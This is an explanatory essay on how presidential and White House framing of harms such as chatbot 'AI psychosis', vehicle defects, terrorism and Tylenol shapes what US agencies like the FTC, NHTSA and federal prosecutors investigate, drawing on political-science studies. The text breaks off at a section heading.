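# How executive-branch framing of AI harms shapes what regulators investigate

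## What counts as framing, and how do agencies open investigations?

Federal agencies in the United States choose most of their own investigations. Congress gives an agency a broad mandate, such as policing unfair business practices or finding dangerous defects in cars, but never enough staff to examine everything under it, so the agency has to decide what to look at first. Presidents, cabinet secretaries and White House advisers also talk in public about which dangers are real. In August 2025, on a podcast he co-hosts, White House AI adviser David Sacks compared "AI psychosis", a press label for delusions that chatbot use seems to feed, to the "moral panic" over social media (Gizmodo, *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’*). The next month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they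 test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

Sacks played the harm down, but the FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to look into it, which gives little support to the idea that agencies investigate whatever the White House points to. The FTC inquiry still came with an official description of the danger, though one about children rather than adults. In announcing the orders, the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called children's online safety "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC". Neither man's words may have mattered much, since users had already complained to the FTC about delusions that they blamed on ChatGPT, and such complaints give an agency a reason to act whatever an adviser thinks of them.

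### Frames, agendas and signals

The usual account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 article "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm". Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. An official who blames a fatal crash on a distracted driver promotes driver education, while one who blames it on a failure of driver-assistance software promotes a recall. Both descriptions can be true, and checking an official's facts won't reveal the frame, because its effect comes from what it leaves in the background.

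Agenda-setting concerns the earlier question of whether a subject gets attention at all. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), defined the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials and the people around them are paying serious attention at a given time. He argued that a subject rises on the agenda when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. After a bridge collapse, for example, a repair plan that engineers wrote years earlier can become a bill within weeks. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), added that attention tends to stay stable for years and then jump, often when the public image of a subject changes and new institutions take it up. In their best-known example, Americans first discussed nuclear power as cheap energy under a friendly regulator, and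 later as a hazard for courts, states and hostile congressional committees to address. Framing affected agenda-setting in that case, because the new image brought in the new investigators.

Here, a signal is a public statement that shows an agency what its superiors care about without legally ordering anything. People often confuse signals with formal orders, which officials must obey, and with changes in staff or budget, which alter who can act and what they can afford to do. The FTC experienced all three in 2025. President Trump signed an order on the supervision of independent agencies in February and fired two commissioners in March, and Sacks gave his opinion of AI psychosis in August. Any of these, or none, could have influenced an FTC inquiry opened that September, but only the influence of a statement such as Sacks's or Ferguson's would be an effect of framing.

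Staff and money need separate treatment because a willing agency can still fail to act without them. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, combined a survey of federal executives with more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. Presidents and their proxies had a great deal of control over which rules agencies set out to write, but agencies short of expertise and experience were less likely to finish them, even where the president's control was strong. Bednar also suggests that an agency under tight presidential control may struggle to hire experienced people. The study is about rules, and investigations need fewer procedural steps, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The basic point surely does, because an agency may have nobody who knows how to examine a harm that an official has declared urgent.

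### What sets an investigation going

Most investigations begin with complaints, press coverage, a referral from another public body, or a pattern that staff notice in data they already hold. For vehicles, *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) gives the fullest description of how these lead to an investigation. It was published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which has a little over 90 employees, conducts the investigations.

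The office receives more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month. Manufacturers must send it quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and property damage. Staff also draw on news stories, police and first responders, lawsuits, online forums, foreign governments and whistleblowers. Members of the public can petition for an investigation. Screeners first remove anything unrelated to vehicle safety, such as a complaint about seat upholstery.

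Investigators then place what remains on a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and frequency on the other. Severity combines how bad the injury could be with how much warning a driver would get. In the generic version, a fault that could kill without warning is yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at the other four. A fault that gives good warning and threatens only moderate injury is red only at the highest level. Frequency is a rate, the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, and the office can count only the incidents it learns about.

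According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed further review, and opened 37 new investigations, roughly one for every 2,000 complaints. This ratio overstates how much the agency ignores, because many complaints concern the same defect and manufacturers often recall a vehicle before an investigation opens. Still, it gives an idea of how much discretion the agency has in deciding what to investigate.

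A formal NHTSA case begins with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency aims to finish within eight months. The investigator sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical documents and records of similar incidents, then analyzes the reply. If doubts remain, the case becomes an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months, in which NHTSA can run tests and question rival manufacturers about comparable vehicles. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, a panel of agency experts may review the findings before NHTSA asks for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the Justice Department can go to court to compel it.

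Few cases reach that point, because manufacturers usually recall the vehicle during the investigation. In the years before 2020, the number of formal investigations fell while recalls rose substantially. NHTSA attributed much of this to regular conversations with manufacturers, which led them to recall vehicles earlier. Anyone who measured the agency's concern about defects in those years by its number of open investigations would have concluded that it was falling when it was rising.

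### How the FTC asks questions

The FTC has two main ways to compel answers in consumer protection, each with a different purpose. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to give written answers to specific questions about its business and conduct. The commissioners can use these orders for wide-ranging studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and can publish parts of what they learn (FTC, 2025). A company may ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw an order, but if it defaults, it owes a penalty for each day of noncompliance after a 30-day grace period.

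In possible enforcement cases, staff who suspect an unfair or deceptive practice can use a civil investigative demand to obtain documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects, and the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. To bring a case, the commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law. In an unfairness case, that means a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A serious harm that features prominently in official speeches can therefore still make a poor case.

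The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, but it announced the chatbot study in a press release that quoted its chairman. Outsiders therefore mostly see the activity that the agency chose to announce. This probably makes official statements and FTC activity seem more closely matched than they are, since a chairman has good reason to publicize work that fits the administration's themes.

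The Paperwork Reduction Act restricts larger studies. An agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies within twelve months. Investigations of a particular company are exempt under 44 U.S.C. § 3518, but the exemption doesn't cover general investigations of "an entire industry" unless they are antitrust matters.

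The FTC's attempt to study electronic cigarettes shows how long this process can take. In October 2015 the Commission invited comments on a plan to send 6(b) orders to as many as 15 sellers a year, and it received 37. In November 2016 it published a notice in the Federal Register (2016) that opened a second round of comments, and it asked OMB for a three-year clearance. The FTC still could not send the orders, though e-cigarette sales had been growing fast.

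In one comment, Ho-Chunk, a company with a tobacco-manufacturing division, worried that the data collection itself could prematurely suggest that the industry engaged in predatory marketing or that its products carried unknown health risks. The Commission replied that it was asking only for sales and marketing figures and had no questions about predatory practices, health or safety. This was a reasonable answer to the company, but it meant that the federal government's new baseline on e-cigarettes would contain no information about whether they harmed people.

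The FTC sent its chatbot study to seven companies, below the threshold of ten, so it could begin without OMB's approval. It is unclear whether the Commission chose seven for that reason, but the Act gives an agency in a hurry a reason to study only a few large firms, and it gives the White House a say over industry-wide studies. If OMB refuses approval, multi-member independent commissions can override it by majority vote, though the usefulness of that power depends on whether commissioners face consequences for using it.

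### Can the president tell the FTC what to do?

NHTSA has always answered to the president through the secretary of transportation, but Congress meant the FTC to be more independent. It gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, and under the 1914 statute a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The protection matters for framing because commissioners who are safe in their jobs can treat a White House adviser's opinion as one view among several, whereas the same opinion is harder to distinguish from an instruction if the president can fire them at will.

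Trump began to dismantle the arrangement in his first weeks back in office. His executive order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), requires independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House before publishing them. Their chairmen must consult regularly with OMB and two White House policy councils and must create a post for a White House liaison. OMB reviews the agencies' spending against the president's priorities and may bar them from spending money on particular activities. On questions of law, the views of the president and the attorney general bind every employee. The order does not require White House approval for individual investigations, but the powers over money and priorities could have much the same effect and would leave less of a public record than a veto.

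In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, but told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. So the 3-0 vote for the chatbot study that September came from a Commission without Democrats, while Slaughter's lawsuit was still in the courts. The old protection against removal without cause was still formally in force, but every commissioner had just seen that it did not stop Trump from firing two members.

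The Supreme Court ended the lawsuit on June 29, 2026, with its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The justices voted six to three to strike down the removal protection and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the president must control, because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and judges them in its own proceedings, and sues on behalf of the United States. He answered the objection that Congress had relied on independent agencies by saying that insulation from the president often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The older record should be read with this in mind, because an FTC that ignored the White House in 1995, for example, may have been following a committee chairman. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling unsettles more than a century of law and practice and will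 bring "chaos" to agencies and lower courts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Congress can still set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote, and it can take powers back or move them elsewhere. In the *Slaughter* majority opinion, Roberts declined to define where executive power ends. Citing an earlier case, he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress in legislating. A body that only gathered and published information about new harms from a technology, with no power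 to make rules or bring cases, might therefore still be able to have members whom the president cannot fire at will, though the Court has not decided this.

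## How can a public statement change what an agency looks for?

Even a fact-gathering body whose members the president could not fire would depend on other people for its facts. Someone has to report a harm, the form has to have a place to record it, and the body needs staff to follow it up. A public statement can affect each of these steps without ordering anyone to do anything, and there are at least five routes by which this can happen. The evidence is strongest for the routes involving official categories and public complaints, and weakest for the one involving companies' own records.

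### Inside the agency

When an official publicly calls one danger urgent or another overblown, the staff who propose cases can guess which ones their superiors are now likely to approve. They put those forward and drop the rest. This is hard to document because a case that was never proposed leaves no record of a rejection.

The clearest example began in Congress rather than the White House. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". This provision, the Dickey Amendment, did not forbid research on gun injuries. But *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts that people read it as if it did, and federally funded research effectively halted. Congress had also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency spent on such research, so the amendment's wording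 alone does not explain the halt. Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, gives some reason to think the signal matters more than the money. He found that presidents and congressional committees influence agencies mainly through what a shift in funds signals, rather than through the resources it adds or removes, and that layers of hierarchy slow the response.

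Appointments and budgets can also follow a message. An administration that has called a harm urgent can appoint people who agree and give the responsible office more money to run surveys and open cases it could not afford before. Without such money, gun research stayed limited even after a presidential order. In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama issued a memorandum directing the CDC and other agencies to study the causes of gun violence. The memorandum carried more force than a speech, yet *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counted only three later studies explicitly about firearm injury from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Between 2020 and 2022, the CDC and the NIH awarded more than $150 million for such work, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. By then, the long gap had left the country with fragmented data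 that suited only narrow studies.

Staff cuts can stop an agency from tracking a harm even if officials say nothing about that harm. On April 1, 2025, the Trump administration fired about 10,000 staff of the Department of Health and Human Services. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* describes sharp reductions at the CDC offices that track asthma and tobacco use, though the department later rehired many workers after lawsuits and political pressure. Cutting staff from the tobacco surveys did not require anyone in the administration to call smoking harmless, so a later gap in federal smoking data would be poor evidence of framing.

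An official's wording can become a reporting category, a type of event that a form, rule or database has a place for. The steps are unusually easy to date in the Justice Department's terrorism statistics. On November 8, 2001, the attorney general called defense against terrorist attacks the department's overriding priority. On November 29, President Bush told a conference of U.S. attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, that terrorism must be met with aggressive investigation and certain punishment. In December, the office that supports those prosecutors told them to use terrorism codes first when they logged matters arising from terrorist attacks, and it added a code for hoaxes. In August 2002, it added a code for terrorist financing and told prosecutors to go back and recode the year's cases. A conviction for laundering a terrorist group's money, previously counted as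 money laundering, now counted as terrorism.

The annual count of terrorism-related convictions rose from an average of 35 to about 160 in fiscal year 2002. Justice Department officials attributed the rise partly to direction from the president and the attorney general, and partly to new codes for classifying cases. GAO's *Justice Department* (2003), an audit by Congress's investigative arm, found that prosecutors had first reported 288 convictions and had misclassified at least 132 of them. The count of international terrorism convictions fell from 174 to 43 after a check. The attacks surely led to more terrorism cases, so the audit can't isolate the effect of speeches by the president and the attorney general. But some of the new total came from relabeling cases that prosecutors had already closed.

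Something similar may be under way at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops ways to test AI. A January 2025 executive order called for AI "free from ideological bias". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how NIST then told its outside research partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium in May 2026 and shifted its focus to "AI innovation and adoption". However, the consortium's work may have changed less than the language used to describe it, since NIST still lists task groups on annotating AI risks and on bias in generative AI.

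### Outside the agency

When officials tell the public to watch for a problem, people can start reporting it more. This raises the capture rate, the share of real events of a given type that are recorded, even if the events are no more common. NHTSA saw this happen with Toyota. In August 2009, a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, sped out of control near San Diego and four people died. In October, Toyota announced a recall over floor mats that could trap the accelerator, and in January 2010 it announced another over sticking pedals. Congressional committees then held seven hearings in four months. Complaints of all kinds to NHTSA rose from about 38,000 in 2009 to more than 65,000 in 2010. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reported that 71 percent of the complaints it analyzed about Toyotas accelerating on their own had arrived after the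 October recall.

NHTSA could tell from the incident dates that much of the increase in complaints came from a change in reporting. Over the previous decade, people had filed 64 percent of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed only 42 percent of acceleration complaints that quickly, and 26 percent concerned incidents more than a year old. The agency had received 11 complaints about fatal Toyota incidents in almost ten years before the October recall. It received 39 in the next five months, half of them about events more than two years old. Some of these late complaints may have described real incidents that NHTSA had missed. Complaints about other manufacturers and other faults rose too, probably because many drivers had just learned that they could complain to NHTSA.

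In that case, a crash, two recalls and Congress produced most of the publicity. On September 22, 2025, President Trump himself told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, saying it would raise their babies' risk of autism, a claim that doctors and scientists quickly said the data did not support. Online searches connecting acetaminophen, the active ingredient, with autism and pregnancy rose 1,322 percent, according to CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*. *A Noisy Signal?* (Tezel Yalçın, Yalçın and colleagues, 2026) counted reports linking the drug to autism in the Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects, and found 109 for 2024 and 1,051 for 2025. Consumers rather than health professionals had sent nearly all the reports in the study's sample.

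Tezel Yalçın and colleagues attribute the jump to political rhetoric that September, along with media attention and lawsuits. The rhetoric may well have contributed, but their data stop within three weeks of the briefing and they give only yearly totals, so we can't tell how many of the 1,051 reports came before the briefing. There were 562 reports in 2023, long before Trump spoke.

Formal warnings often fail to increase reporting. European regulators mark some medicines with a black triangle to encourage reports of side effects. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, compared reports on 11 substances in the year before and the year after each joined the list of marked medicines. They found no immediate jump for any substance, a gradual rise for two and a gradual fall for three. Publicity seems to matter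 more than official status. If so, an offhand remark by a president could prompt more reports than a regulator's notice.

Companies may also change what they log and disclose. Suppose officials keep warning about chatbots and children. A company expecting questions adds a "minor" tag to its incident log and trains support staff to flag messages from parents, but adds nothing for adults who develop delusions. If a regulator later asks about both, the company can quickly find the children's cases, but the adults' cases are scattered through years of untagged text, so even an honest answer would underreport them. There is little direct evidence that this happens, partly because outsiders rarely see how companies sort their records. The closest example is NIST's change of priorities. Its consortium began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, who could adopt the new vocabulary in their own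 work, but it is unknown whether any of them changed an incident log.

### Two equally common harms

These routes can compound one another. Suppose harms A and B each cause 1,000 incidents a year, and officials talk only about A. People report 100 cases of A and 20 of B. The agency divides its 60 investigators in proportion to those reports, and each investigator finds four more cases.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
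|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases people report | 100 | 20 |
| Investigators | 50 | 10 |
| Cases investigators find | 200 | 40 |
| Total in the record | 300 | 60 |
| Capture rate | 30% | 6% |

The ratio is still five to one, but the investigators have made the distortion more convincing, because the gap has grown from 80 cases to 240 and most of the cases now come from professionals. If the agency assigns staff by the new totals, A gets 50 investigators again. The best clue that something is wrong is the number of cases per investigator, which is four for both harms.

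In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a result that describes the same trap. They studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime. In their simplest model, an urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in one neighborhood and black balls for those in another. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes. The ball is then returned, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color is added.

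When the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the share of balls for A eventually settles at a random value, usually not one half. That value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls for A and B. An urn that began with 100 balls for A and 20 for B would settle at 83 percent for A on average, and usually between 77 and 90 percent. Further patrols don't reveal that the rates are equal, because the officer mostly goes to the neighborhood that already has more balls.

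The result for unequal rates is more extreme. If the officer discovers crime on 10 percent of visits to neighborhood A and 11 percent of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, whatever the starting numbers. Given enough time, it would therefore correct a mistaken emphasis on A and then overshoot. But the correction can take a very long time. If A started with 100 balls and B with 20, B would catch up only when each had around a billion.

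Reports from residents reduce the effect, since they don't depend on where the police go. Ensign and colleagues tested this with figures from Oakland, California, where 56.7 percent of police should have gone to the busier of two areas, based on estimated drug use. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all the police there. When it gave residents' reports equal weight, it came closer to the right split but still missed it. They propose discounting discovered crimes more heavily in places that police visit more often. In the two-harm example, dividing the cases found by the number of investigators makes a similar correction.

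A federal agency differs from this model in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, and they warn that their remedy might fail otherwise. In the two-harm example the reports are already skewed, so an agency could not safely rely on them to correct its investigators. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues on Bogotá, in which districts whose residents reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots regardless of the real crime rate. An investigation can also generate complaints by making news. Complaints about Toyota acceleration jumped in March 2004, when NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's electronic throttles.

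NHTSA's risk matrix, however, keeps the agency from simply following the number of complaints. A successful investigation can also end in a recall that reduces the harm, whereas discovering a crime in the urn model does nothing to prevent the next one. Nor can we safely infer the direction of a bias from the existence of a feedback loop. When Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore, some systems drifted toward over-policing White neighborhoods, contrary to the earlier findings on Oakland.

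### Other explanations for the same pattern

Officials and agencies can emphasize the same harms even when the officials' framing hasn't influenced the agencies, because officials may be repeating what an agency has already found. On February 24, 2010, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood testified to a House committee about Toyota's accelerator pedals. In *Toyota Gas Pedals*, LaHood (2010) set out to explain recalls that NHTSA had already pressed the company to make, so here the secretary was following his agency.

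The official and the agency may also be reacting to the same event. Federal prosecutors would have brought more terrorism cases after September 11 even if the president had said nothing about the attacks.

Congress, the courts or the press may be driving both a public statement and what an agency looks for. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 article about the FTC in the magazine Regulation, argued that Congress can steer an agency without explicit instructions, because appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents. Anyone who watched only the White House would miss this. Newspapers can have a similar effect. The Justice Department changed which conviction figures it published after a Philadelphia Inquirer article accused it of inflating them. In Bendor and Moe's (1985) model, agencies, politicians and interest groups keep adapting to one another.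 On that view, there may be no clear answer to who influenced whom, since a president's speech may respond to complaints that an earlier speech encouraged.

### Four tests for the later cases

Four questions help to tell framing from its rivals, though none can settle a case alone.

If an agency was already investigating before a public statement, the statement can't explain why it started, though it may have sped up or redirected the work. Toyota complaints began climbing in September 2009, five months before LaHood testified. The terrorism codes, by contrast, followed the speeches by a few weeks. Even when the statement came first, the timing is only modest evidence of its influence, because officials often know what an agency is about to announce and may speak first for that reason.

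One sign that a public statement influenced an agency is that the agency pursued the named harm and neglected comparable ones. A study of the Tylenol briefing's effects, led by the emergency physician Jeremy Faust, is a good model for this comparison. Emergency-room orders for acetaminophen fell 10 percent for pregnant patients and did not change for comparable women who weren't pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026). A shortage of the drug would have affected both groups. Comparisons of agency investigations will rarely be this clear, because harms differ in severity and in how well the law fits them. If the FTC investigated harm to children and ignored harm to adults, for example, it might have done so because it expected the children's cases to be easier to win.

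Comparing federal departments with bodies outside the president's control can help show whether a White House message or a real increase in harm drew regulators' attention. A message should affect federal departments more than it affects state attorneys general or foreign regulators, while an increase in harm should draw the attention of all of them. Gun research allows a similar comparison, though the pressure came from Congress. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding work on gun injuries after 1996. This suggests that the CDC retreated because of pressure on the CDC rather than a general loss of interest. But the institute funded criminal-justice research, which tends to focus on deterrence rather than the social causes of violence, so the work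 that continued addressed different questions.

Such comparisons have limits. Berry and Gersen point out in the Yale Law Journal that a study of a single agency cannot show how the agency's design affects its response to politics, because the design almost never changes. Different agencies seldom produce work that is easy to compare. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FTC is also a much weaker example of a body outside the president's control.

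Publicity helped to bring about a long inquiry into Toyota's electronics, but it did not determine the findings. In 2010 several witnesses told Congress that faulty electronics were making Toyotas accelerate, and NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers found no electronic flaw that could cause the large throttle openings drivers had described. NHTSA concluded that in most of the low-speed cases where brakes had seemed to fail, the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. LaHood accepted this and announced that "the verdict is in", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

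An agency can pass this last test too easily if it never collects the evidence that would support different priorities. In the two-harm example, the 50 investigators assigned to A keep finding real cases of A, so the evidence would seem to justify their work as long as nobody looked harder for B.

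## Do agencies measurably follow what presidents say?

A single case can seldom pass all four tests, because an investigation that follows a speech has too many other possible explanations. Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by comparing, over many years, how often presidents talk about an issue and how many cases the government then brings. Most have studied U.S. attorneys' offices, which enforce the same laws across the country and log their cases in a common database. The president can fire U.S. attorneys at will, so they are more exposed to presidential influence than most regulators. Any effect on their work is probably larger than it would have been at the FTC, for example, before 2026.

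### Drug speeches and drug cases

In *Policy Signals and Executive Governance*, Whitford and Yates (2003) came closest to testing the effect of speech itself. They treated presidents' public remarks about illegal drugs as signals to the officials who enforce drug laws, and compared those remarks with federal prosecutors' drug caseloads. Prosecutors brought more drug cases when presidents talked more about drugs. They extended the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and local enforcement in *Presidential rhetoric and the public agenda* (2009), and concluded that a president who chooses issues and words carefully can drive policy by speaking.

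The result is plausible because prosecutors have more possible cases than they have time to pursue. The Justice Department's manual lets a U.S. attorney decline a provable case that serves "no substantial Federal interest", and current law-enforcement priorities help define that interest (Boldt and Boyd, 2018, *The Political Responsiveness of Violent Crime Prosecution*). A prosecutor who has heard the president call drugs an emergency can therefore take a drug case and decline a fraud case without breaking any rule.

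Presidential speeches and enforcement can rise together because both respond to the same events. If cocaine use surges, the police make more drug arrests and the president talks more about drugs, even if no prosecutor listens to the speeches. Both can also respond to public opinion. Rogowski's *Public Opinion and Presidents Unilateral Policy Agendas* builds on research in which presidents' rhetoric follows public opinion, and the same opinion can reach a prosecutor through the local news. Presidents may also influence the public, but according to *When the President Speaks…*, Whitford and Yates assume that presidents sway public opinion on drugs without testing it. Their results therefore tell us little about whether speeches lead people to report more.

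Speeches also tend to come with orders. In a 2013 memo, Attorney General Eric Holder told U.S. attorneys not to charge drug quantities that would trigger mandatory minimum sentences for certain low-level defendants. Jeff Sessions, President Trump's first attorney general, withdrew that policy in a 2017 memo. If someone repeated the drug study for those years and counted only speeches, they would attribute any effects the memos had to the speeches.

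Lauren Mattioli, a political scientist who also studies presidents' rhetoric on crime, told The Bowdoin Orient (2025) that the theory she finds most compelling is that presidents carefully choose prosecutors who already share their policy preferences. On this account, a president who worries about drugs talks about them and also appoints people who would have prosecuted drug cases even without the speeches. To separate the effect of speeches from the effect of appointments, a researcher would have to follow the same prosecutor while the president's emphasis changed.

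Boldt and Boyd used a measure that is less likely to rise just because crime does. Using records from 89 U.S. attorneys' offices for 1996 to 2011, they examined whether prosecutors pursued or declined each violent-crime matter, such as a bank robbery, a kidnapping or a firearms offense. More crime gives prosecutors more matters to consider, but no obvious reason to accept a larger proportion, and a busy office might accept fewer. They found that the priorities of the president, Congress and the local public strongly influenced many of these decisions. This is better evidence of presidential influence than raw caseloads, although the president was only one influence among several. Investigators may also prepare violent-crime cases more carefully when they expect prosecutors to welcome them, which would raise the acceptance rate too.

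Two related works suggest the pattern extends beyond drugs and violence. *Bureaucratic discretion, agency structure, and democratic responsiveness* (Whitford, 2002) found evidence of national political oversight in how U.S. attorneys prosecuted regulatory crimes, which are closer to the work of the FTC or NHTSA. *The Politics of Federal Prosecution* (Boyd, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) found that politics affects U.S. attorneys at nearly every stage of their service and influences how they bargain over pleas and when they seize assets.

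Presidents may influence agencies less when they play down a problem than when they call for action on it. *The Impact of Presidential Speeches on the Bureaucracy* (Eshbaugh-Soha, 2008) compared positive and negative presidential speeches on civil rights with the number of criminal cases that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division filed. Positive speeches increased the number of cases, but negative speeches had no effect. Eshbaugh-Soha argues that this is partly because officials have enough discretion to resist a president who opposes their agency's core task. If this holds elsewhere, an adviser who dismisses a harm, as Sacks did with AI psychosis, should have less effect than one who calls for action. However, lawyers who joined the division to bring civil rights cases may be unusually hard to discourage, so the result might not apply to other agencies.

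### Publicity changed more than charges

Donald Trump, who had campaigned on immigration and street crime, succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Political scientists used the change to compare what federal prosecutors publicized with what they charged. The researchers compared 31,408 press releases that U.S. attorneys' offices issued between January 2024 and August 2025, week by week, with Justice Department records of charges in 90 offices.

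About 1.7 percent of federal prosecutors' press releases carried an immigration tag in Biden's last year, compared with 15.4 percent under Trump. Immigration's share of charges also rose, by about ten percentage points, but it started at roughly 60 percent. Immigration crime already made up most of what prosecutors charged under Biden, though they hardly mentioned it in press releases. Someone who read only the releases would have wrongly concluded that prosecutors began pursuing it in 2025.

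| Type of offense | Share of press releases under Trump, compared with Biden | Share of charges under Trump, compared with Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.2 times as large | 1.17 times as large |
| Violent crime | 0.86 times as large | 0.80 times as large |
| White-collar crime | 0.91 times as large | 0.74 times as large |
| Drugs | No significant change | Down about 4 percentage points |

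Trump had campaigned on violent crime too, yet its share of charges fell by a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prosecutors simply follow speeches. The share probably fell because prosecutors and agents working on immigration had less time for anything else. But a smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer cases. If immigration charges rose by a little over half and the number of other charges stayed the same, the other offenses would still drop from 40 to 30 percent of the total.

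Publicity can change faster than charging because it takes much less work. A prosecutor needs evidence, cooperative investigators and a grand jury to get an indictment, whereas a press officer can write a release in an afternoon. An office might also describe the same fraud by a noncitizen simply as fraud under one president and draw attention to the defendant's immigration status under the next. The FTC's announcements could be distorted in the same way.

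Mattioli's explanation, the choice of like-minded people, can't account for all of the new publicity. When the Trump administration replaced a U.S. attorney, that office's immigration releases nearly doubled. But the change of president itself was associated with a rise of about 279 percent, and U.S. attorneys who had stayed on from the Biden years also increased their immigration messages. The choice of like-minded people could still account for much of the change in charges, because the researchers did not run the same comparison for those.

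The study also cannot separate the effect of Trump's words from that of other changes. The deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, sent prosecutors a memo on "Operation Take Back America", an initiative against illegal immigration, and agents from the DEA and the federal firearms bureau joined in immigration enforcement. The memo gave prosecutors a reason to pursue immigration cases, and the additional agents gave them more cases to pursue. The data also end less than eight months into the new administration, so they would miss any charges that took longer to prepare.

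### Appointments, budgets and elections

Older studies show that agencies respond to presidents, but they mostly measure things other than speech. In "Regulatory Performance and Presidential Administration" (1982), Terry Moe followed the output of three independent commissions, including the FTC, and found that it shifted from one administration to the next. Because Moe compared whole administrations, the differences reflect everything a new president brings, from commissioners to budgets. In "The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy" (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman looked for the specific causes by tracing the output of seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure, and new leadership mattered most, ahead of budgets, legislation and signals from Congress.

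Some later changes in enforcement also have explanations other than speeches. The Food and Drug Administration's enforcement actions fell by more than half between 2000 and 2005. *Policy Making and the President's Enforcement Power* (Kiker and Lewis, 2017) cites research that traces this drop to guidance documents and George W. Bush's political appointees. An appointee can cause such a drop by no longer sending cases forward, even if the president says nothing about enforcement.

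*Tipping the Scales* (2015) found that between 1993 and 2008, prosecutors were more likely to file public corruption cases against defendants from the opposition party before an election than after it, compared with cases against members of the president's own party. The study links this to the ambitions of prosecutors, who often need their party's leaders to help them get their next job. Prosecutors can guess what those leaders want without hearing it in a speech, so some of what looks like a response to presidents' statements may be prosecutors acting on their own guesses.

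### What federal executives report

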